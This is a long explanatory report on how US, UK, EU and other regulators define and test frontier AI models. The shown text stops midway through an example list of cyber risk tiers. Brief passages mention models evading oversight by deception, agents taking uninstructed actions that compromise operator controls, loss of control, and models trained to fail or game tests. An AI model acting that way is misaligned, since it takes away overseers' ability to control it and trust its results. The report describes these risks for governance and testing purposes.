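# Guidance on Frontier Model Risks from the US AI Safety Institute and International Regulators

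## The government bodies and the force of their guidance

Frontier model risks are the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as expert help for someone who wants to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Since 2023 the United States, Britain, the European Union and several other governments have set up technical offices to study these risks. These offices test models, often before public release, and publish advice on how developers should test and protect what they build. Nearly all of this advice is voluntary. Developers break no law by ignoring American or British recommendations, but those that defy the European Commission can now face heavy fines.

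The American office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and standards and does not regulate. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. This report uses "the US institute" for the office under all three names.

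A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, in practice a large general-purpose system of the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release. A model that qualifies one year may not the next, and lawmakers and officials use different cutoffs.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. A tester might ask a model virology questions, or have it attack a simulated company network and see how far it gets. Evaluation by an outside body before public release is usually called pre-deployment testing.

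A company safety framework is a policy in which a developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Governments wanted their own testers largely because each company writes its own framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has a dangerous capability.

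### The US institute under three names

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, while ministers and company heads were meeting at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier. He directed NIST to set up the institute to support the Commerce Department's duties under that order, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which also named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director.

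The institute's original brief was broad. The Commerce Department (2023) wanted it to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks and "address known impacts". In May 2024, as a second summit opened in Seoul, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released a strategic vision for the institute. By then the risks under consideration included those to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). The Commerce Department announced a plan for a global network of such institutes at the same time. Within a year of Biden's order, it had also gathered about 280 members into a consortium on AI safety.

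None of this was based on an act of Congress, except for one binding requirement in Biden's order. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the requirement, but the institute stayed open.

In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and gave it a new brief. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute had never issued a mandatory standard.

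The 2025 brief has six parts. The institute is to:

- write security guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national-security risks;
- assess American and adversary systems and the state of international competition;
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models;
- coordinate with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
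- represent American interests abroad.

That list omits public safety, individual rights and the authentication of AI-generated content. Much of it concerns competition with foreign developers, which the founding announcement did not mention. After the change, the institute continued to test for dangerous capabilities, with a narrower focus, and remained part of NIST.

The second renaming changed much less. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new wording applies to every non-statutory document of the executive branch. The institute's name changed to match within two weeks. Its current mission, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence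 (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's six parts almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI". The only other difference is that Lutnick told the institute to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, while the current text mentions only "NIST staff".

Under that mission, the institute's tests "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave the list open, but dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate are a lower priority. The institute must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so officials who compare testing methods with European colleagues must also resist at least some of the rules those colleagues enforce. As "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government, the institute also depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it examines,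 since they can decline to sign an agreement.

### Who runs it, and with what money

The US institute has changed directors repeatedly in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired that person within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has also served as acting director since then. The Senate confirmed Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, to the NIST post in May.

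Control has meanwhile shifted towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the institute, and that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to them. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress a finding that embarrasses a company. Others told the Associated Press that proximity to the president might bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

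Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about half of one per cent of NIST's budget, and about one-eighth of what the British government spends on its counterpart. For fiscal 2027 the administration wants to raise the figure to $27 million while cutting NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1,847 million to $854 million. According to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), about $11 million of the increase would go to testing American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats, and $5 million to "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models" and to promoting AI that protects free speech and American values. The request also covers 34 new posts, but these belong to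 NIST's wider AI programme, so they are a poor guide to the size of the institute's own staff. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November, when *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported on the Senate's plans ahead of an 11 December funding deadline.

The $5 million for publishing contrasts with later reports that the institute had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, which Senator Budd's office (2026) raised in a June 2026 letter to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". As of December, that is too sweeping. NIST's news list for the institute includes summer assessments of two Chinese models (GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3), an account of joint work with the British institute, and two guidance documents under the CAISSI name, one of them a draft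 open for comment until 22 February 2027. But all the model assessments on that list that the institute issued alone in 2026 concern Chinese systems. It is therefore easier for an outsider to find out how American officials think a test should be run than how a new American model performed in one.

Some members of Congress want to establish the institute in law. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this, rename the institute again (as the Center for AI Security and Innovation) and authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would help insulate the institute from political influence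 and make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate. The second claim is more convincing than the first, because NIST already has a statute and a Senate-confirmed director, and the White House still drew the institute's staff towards itself.

### Britain, the European Union and the Network

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the closest equivalent to the US institute and is better funded. The government formed it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 from an earlier task force, and placed it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyber-attacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick ordered a similar narrowing of the US institute four months later. Like the US institute, UK AISI has no statute behind it. It relies on developers to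 give it access to models for testing, and it cannot delay a release.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, a 2024 law. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act's duties for these developers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. The Commission can first demand documents and information from a developer. If it still cannot tell whether the developer is complying, or if it has reason to suspect a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can call for measures to reduce the risk. It can also have the developer restrict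 the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for refusing access for an evaluation. This is the sharpest contrast with the American and British arrangements, under which a company that refuses loses some goodwill and may get bad press. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review any fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

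Officials from these bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). According to the UK government, it was formed in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from its name and announced a shared focus on the science of measurement, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The Network has no power over developers or its members. It produces shared methods, such as a list of good practices for evaluations, and each government decides what to do with them.

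Several of the smaller members run institutes of their own:

- Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and has used it mainly to write guides on evaluation and on red-teaming (testing by deliberate attack).
- South Korea placed its institute in a state electronics laboratory in November 2024. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute in law, but leaves inspections and fines to the science ministry.
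- Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, whose researchers have worked on joint tests of models in several languages.
- Canada founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, much of it for research. Its abbreviation is also CAISI, a trap for anyone reading documents from 2025.

China is not a member of the Network. Its nearest counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of universities and laboratories formed in early 2025 that represents the country at international meetings. The association has no regulatory power, which lies with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since August 2023, the regulator has required providers of public chatbots that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register. A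 national standards committee, TC260, publishes technical documents, including an AI safety governance framework first published in 2024.

### Guidance, standard and rule

These bodies produce texts that look alike but differ considerably in force. Guidance is published advice that no one is legally required to follow. For example, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a NIST draft now open for comment, covers how to measure the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. Developers may adopt all, part or none of it.

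A technical standard comes from a standards body, whose members negotiate and agree on its wording. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and an auditor can certify a company against it. Following the standard is also voluntary, but it at least gives auditors a fixed text to check a company against, and a certified company that fails an audit loses its certificate.

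The AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that fails in these duties can face the fines described above, whether or not it agreed to them. Congress has passed no equivalent for frontier models. The closest American rules are state laws, such as the one California enacted in 2025.

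Voluntary guidance can gain force when the law or government purchasing gives companies a reason to follow it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting the AI Act's binding duties. Those that don't sign have to show this some other way. European standards bodies are working on standards that will carry a similar legal benefit. In the US, the institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when federal offices buy AI, so a company with no other interest in NIST's advice may follow it to make a sale.

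The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It was finalised in August 2026 but had still not been released the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies that have seen the framework can follow it, but nobody else can tell whether they do.

### Powers compared

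In the table, "compel access" means a legal power to make an unwilling developer open its model to testing.

| Body | Legal basis | Can it compel access? | Can it fine or block? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute (CAISSI) | Executive decision, within NIST; a bill to put it into law is before Congress | No; voluntary agreements | No | Draft guidance, assessments of Chinese models, some joint work with UK AISI |
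| UK AISI | Government decision, within a ministry; no statute | No; voluntary access | No | Test reports, research, free testing software |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and the AI Act | Yes, through the Commission, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, through the Commission: fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Guidelines, the Code of Practice, reporting templates |
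| The Network | Agreement among ten members | No | No | Shared testing practices, results of joint exercises |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Government decision, within a public agency | No | No | Guides on evaluation and red-teaming |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act | No; the science ministry holds powers of inspection | No; the ministry can fine | Research and evaluation methods |
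| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Government designation of a university centre | No | No | Research, joint test reports |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government programme; no statute | No | No | Research |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | National laws and the 2023 measures on generative AI | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes; it can penalise providers and suspend services | Regulations, lists of registered services |

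## Which models count as frontier models

Governments and international bodies define frontier models in three ways. Most laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A US presidential order of June 2026 relies on a classified test of hacking ability. International bodies tend to compare a model with the best ones of its time. A model can therefore meet one government's definition but not another's, so the EU can require its developer to provide documents and run safety tests while California requires nothing.

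### Training compute

Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to agree first on what makes a model dangerous. The European Commission (2025) included two ways of estimating it in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act. One starts from the model's architecture. For an ordinary language model, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

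where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens of data needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^13) operations, or about 5 × 10^25. The other method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. Twenty thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, would take about 72 days to reach the same total.

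The EU uses two training compute thresholds. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Above 10^25 operations, EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's summary, *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this higher threshold, or of learning that it will, and must explain how it estimated the figure, the trade news site PPC Land reported.

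A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

California set its compute threshold ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model under the law must be general in its output, adaptable to many tasks and trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold for its reporting duty. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

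*California SB 53* (2025) warns in its findings that models that come from smaller companies or are "behind the frontier" may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

New York and South Korea also set their thresholds at 10^26. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's wording, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators first passed also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can transfer much of the stronger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to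 a presidential decree, which covers a model only if it also uses the most advanced technology available and is capable of serious harm to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

### The classified test in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It contains no compute figure. Section 3, on the release of frontier models, sets out the following arrangement in the text that appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

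1. **The test.** The secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The War Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult NIST, among others. The order does not mention the US institute.
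2. **The threshold.** The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
3. **The check on a particular model.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
4. **Access.** If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
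5. **The partners.** The developer and the government together choose which organisations get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
6. **The limit.** Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release, so officials could finish their examination while the developer is still changing the model. The designation also treats a high-scoring model as a useful tool as well as a danger, because another part of the order directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models for their own defence, where appropriate.

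A test of ability avoids the main weakness of measuring compute, because a model that is skilled at hacking will still score as skilled if its developer finds a way to train it with less compute. But this test covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition. Officials can test only the models that developers bring them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

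The bar on licensing only limits how anyone may interpret section 3. It doesn't remove any power the government has from other sources, so developers would be unwise to treat it as a promise that the government will never stop a release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

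In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August that, according to a White House official, the voluntary framework had been completed on time and talks on next steps had begun. CBS News reported that the framework was still secret in September, and no public version appears to have followed. Outsiders therefore have only the order, which does not define "covered frontier model".

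The main published objection, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the position to catch an error. The order is less clear about who decides. It first directs officials to "determine the threshold" and then adds that "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read strictly, this gives the director only the threshold, and a later clause leaves the decision on each model to "the Federal Government". But the order names no other official to make that decision, so the objection probably holds in practice.

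The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. However, they receive money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be better placed to find technical mistakes than to resist a director who wanted a particular answer. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, which would be easier because those criteria need not reveal anything about the test.

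The order gives no reasons for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. Realistic hacking tasks may contain software flaws that nobody has yet fixed, or reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers hardest to stop. Developers who knew the tasks could also train a model to fail them, or to pass them without gaining any wider skill. These reasons justify hiding the tasks, but they are weaker reasons for hiding the capability threshold. Officials could say, for instance, that a covered model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and still keep every detail of the test secret. This would carry some risk, because an adversary would learn what American officials worry about. But without such a statement, a foreign regulator cannot adopt the threshold or check a model against it.

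Secrecy also creates a risk for the companies. The Congressional Research Service points out that storing sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems would make those systems a target, so a developer that takes part has to trust the government to protect its model as well as assess it.

### Comparison with the most advanced models

The Network describes the models it deals with as having "cutting-edge capabilities". The companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 similarly defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. The test under EU law is also whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models", and the 10^25 figure serves as evidence that they do. According to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission has broad leeway in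 deciding whether a model meets this test.

A relative definition has no numerical threshold to update. It suits a research network, whose members only have to decide which models to study. As a basis for legal duties, it has two problems. First, someone must choose the comparison models and the tests, and a developer cannot know those choices in advance. Second, a model can stop counting as a frontier model without becoming any safer. Suppose that the best model in January can hack a hospital's network, and that by December five others can do it better. The January model is no longer a frontier model, but it is just as dangerous to the hospital, and perhaps more so if anyone can now download it. California's legislators had this kind of case in mind when they wrote of models behind the frontier.

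### A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations

Some models fall between the European and Californian thresholds. For example, Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The table shows how each definition applies to a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Source of the definition | Test | How later training counts | Is the model covered? |
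|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data count towards the total | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes count | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Close to California's wording | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, plus two further conditions | The total is cumulative | No |
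| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | Only through its effect on the score | Nobody outside the government and the developer can tell |
| The Network | "Cutting-edge capabilities" | Only through its effect on ability | Depends on the other models of the day |

Further training can change these answers. If the developer uses another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition then applies, because the count is cumulative according to both the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and Orrick. The EU already covered the model, so nothing changes there.

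Suppose instead that the developer uses those 6 × 10^25 operations to have a model generate synthetic data for the training run. A recital to the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the cumulative total, so the European count is again 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total under that law is still 5 × 10^25. Two companies that use the same amount of compute could then be classified differently under SB 53.

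The Commission's guidelines generally presume that a second company becomes the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than one-third of the original training compute. For the model in the table, one-third is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations takes on a provider's duties, while one that adds 1 × 10^25 normally does not. Technology's Legal Edge stresses that the wider test is still case by case and depends on whether the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A case-by-case test is sensible because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. SB 53 does not set a similar fraction for modified models.

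Recent figures from Anthropic make the difference between the thresholds much more important. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If so, the company counts operations much as California's frontier model law does, and some of the most capable models in the world are not "frontier models" under that law.

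The law may still cover Anthropic. Another LessWrong user replied to backslashN that "most" does not rule out larger models, and suggested that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be above the threshold. One model above it is enough to make a company a frontier developer in California. But some duties, such as publishing a report when a new frontier model comes out, apply only to models above the threshold, so Anthropic would be publishing voluntarily for a model below it.

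Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. As algorithms improve, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. The EU's lower threshold will take longer to become outdated, but it covers some models that are now well behind the best. Unreliable outside estimates would also complicate enforcement, because a regulator would have to get the compute figure from the developer to know whether a model exceeds the threshold.

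Developers have started to discuss other measures. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a stronger model. Unlike compute, it would reflect better algorithms at that stage. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models gain much of their ability in programming and science, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hack.

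### "Super intelligence" in federal usage

While lawmakers elsewhere were refining their definitions of frontier models, the US government began calling AI "super intelligence", a term Trump announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A State Department official then told American diplomats to use it in all their documents and positions, according to Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). A week later Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which led to the US institute's latest name.

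The order defines "super intelligence" as what a 2020 statute calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. In federal documents, the new term therefore covers even an email spam filter. In its alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, the law firm Wiley (2026) concludes that the order changes the terminology but not the scope of federal law. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. So does Executive Order 14409, and its category of covered frontier models is unaffected.

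The order does not define what would make an intelligence "super" or where a frontier model would fall within the category. It gave Kratsios, the science adviser, 60 days to propose a federal definition in legislative language, along with possible changes to existing statutes (Dickey, 2026, *AI by any other name?*). The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal appears to have been published.

The term "super intelligence" causes confusion because it already had a meaning. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described it as an existing term of art. Researchers use it for systems that far surpass people across most kinds of thinking. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban "artificial superintelligence", which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of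 tasks. American officials now have to explain that the super intelligence their agencies are buying is different from the superintelligence some members of Congress want to ban. NIST has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its topic page, *Super intelligence*, still offers the "AI Risk Management Framework".

Foreign officials can for now read "AI" wherever an American document has "SI". The US statutory definition closely follows one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, and the EU based its own definition on a later OECD version. Joint texts are harder. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the term AI in any applicable setting, as far as the law permits, but the Network has "Advanced AI" in its name and the EU's law has "AI" in its title. Officials can get around this with a footnote.

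A new statutory definition would be harder to work around. If Kratsios proposes one that covers only very capable systems or adds a performance test, an American commitment on "SI" could apply to fewer models than a European commitment on "AI". Negotiators would then have to agree on which systems a joint text covers before they could discuss how to test them. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and state laws.

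## What official documents count as a severe risk

The US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance covers risks from deliberate misuse and sets no minimum size of harm. EU law adds accidents, loss of control and damage to society, and also sets no minimum. California and New York count only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Under all these texts, developers choose how capable a model must be before they treat it as dangerous.

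### Misuse risk in NIST AI 800-1

The US AI Safety Institute's main document on the subject is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which exists only in draft. The second draft (2025) defines misuse risk as the risk "that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". As elsewhere in NIST's work, "risk" combines the probability of a harm with its magnitude.

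The guidance is about harm to public safety, a term the institute uses broadly to include national security, economic security and public health. Its examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Such images harm individuals, so the institute did not mean to limit the guidance to disasters.

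A footnote excludes accidents, and loss of control is mostly outside the guidance too. The draft's definition of a dual-use foundation model does include models that can evade human oversight by deception, but a model escaping without being told to would not be deliberate misuse. Federal agencies have since dealt with that danger separately. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt.

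NIST AI 800-1 counts only the additional risk that a model introduces, which the institute calls marginal risk. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack with a search engine and existing software, and a 3% chance with a new model's help. If the attack would kill 100 people, the model raises the expected toll from two deaths to three. The marginal risk is therefore one expected death, but a developer that ignored the baseline would report three.

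The institute sets out seven objectives, each with recommended practices:

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use, and estimates how likely and how harmful each kind of misuse would be.
2. Plan to manage the risk. The developer matches each expected ability with safeguards and sets aside the time and money to build them.
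3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary. One suggested measure is to require two people to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
4. Measure the risk. The developer tests the model's abilities and has a red team try to get around its safeguards.
5. Mitigate the risk before release. If the safeguards are inadequate, the developer considers modifying or delaying the release.
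6. Monitor and respond to misuse. The developer watches for abuse, rewards people who find weaknesses and promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith.
7. Disclose how it manages the risk, including in regular public reports.

The first objective depends on what the institute calls a threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model, what they would do with it, how the model would help and what harm would follow. One ability may need several profiles. For instance, a criminal gang and a foreign government would make different use of a model that automatically finds software flaws.

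The U.S. AI Safety Institute changed its advice on acceptable risk between the two drafts. In July 2024, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advised developers to identify a level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable, define a threshold for each threat profile, and document those thresholds. In January 2025, the institute instead advised them to match abilities to safeguards and consider "organizational risk tolerances". Under the second draft, developers should still document that each release falls within their tolerance, but the institute no longer asks them to record what that tolerance is. An outsider would therefore find it harder to notice if a developer raised its tolerance just before a release.

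Two smaller changes also made the guidance less demanding. The first draft advised developers to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling a release if they could not manage its risks, and the second leaves out cancelling. The first draft also recommended red teams of outside experts who are meaningfully independent of the developer, while the second makes independence one factor to consider when choosing a team.

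The second draft is more useful for measuring risk. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes the additions made after more than 70 experts commented, including appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. The institute also put more emphasis on marginal risk and added advice for developers of open models and for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers.

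NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 and appears never to have finalised it. NIST's news list for the institute shows the second draft but no final version. The timing probably contributed, as the institute released the draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidelines. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the draft also cites a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, as a basis for its work.

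### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", through the products that other companies build on the model.

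This definition is too general for a developer to test a model against. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the Code of Practice, provides a procedure. Signatories must always assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons significantly easier to develop.
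- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's suggestions include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination and concentration of power. Some of these harms would build up over years, without any single event that an official could call an incident. Developers have more discretion over these risks than over manipulation, which they must always assess. For example, a developer can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to mental health and not assess that risk further.

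For each specified risk, the developer defines a series of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. A developer might, for instance, define three tiers for cyber offence:

1. The model finds known flaws in small programs.
2. It breaks into a simulated office network without human help in at least three of ten attempts.
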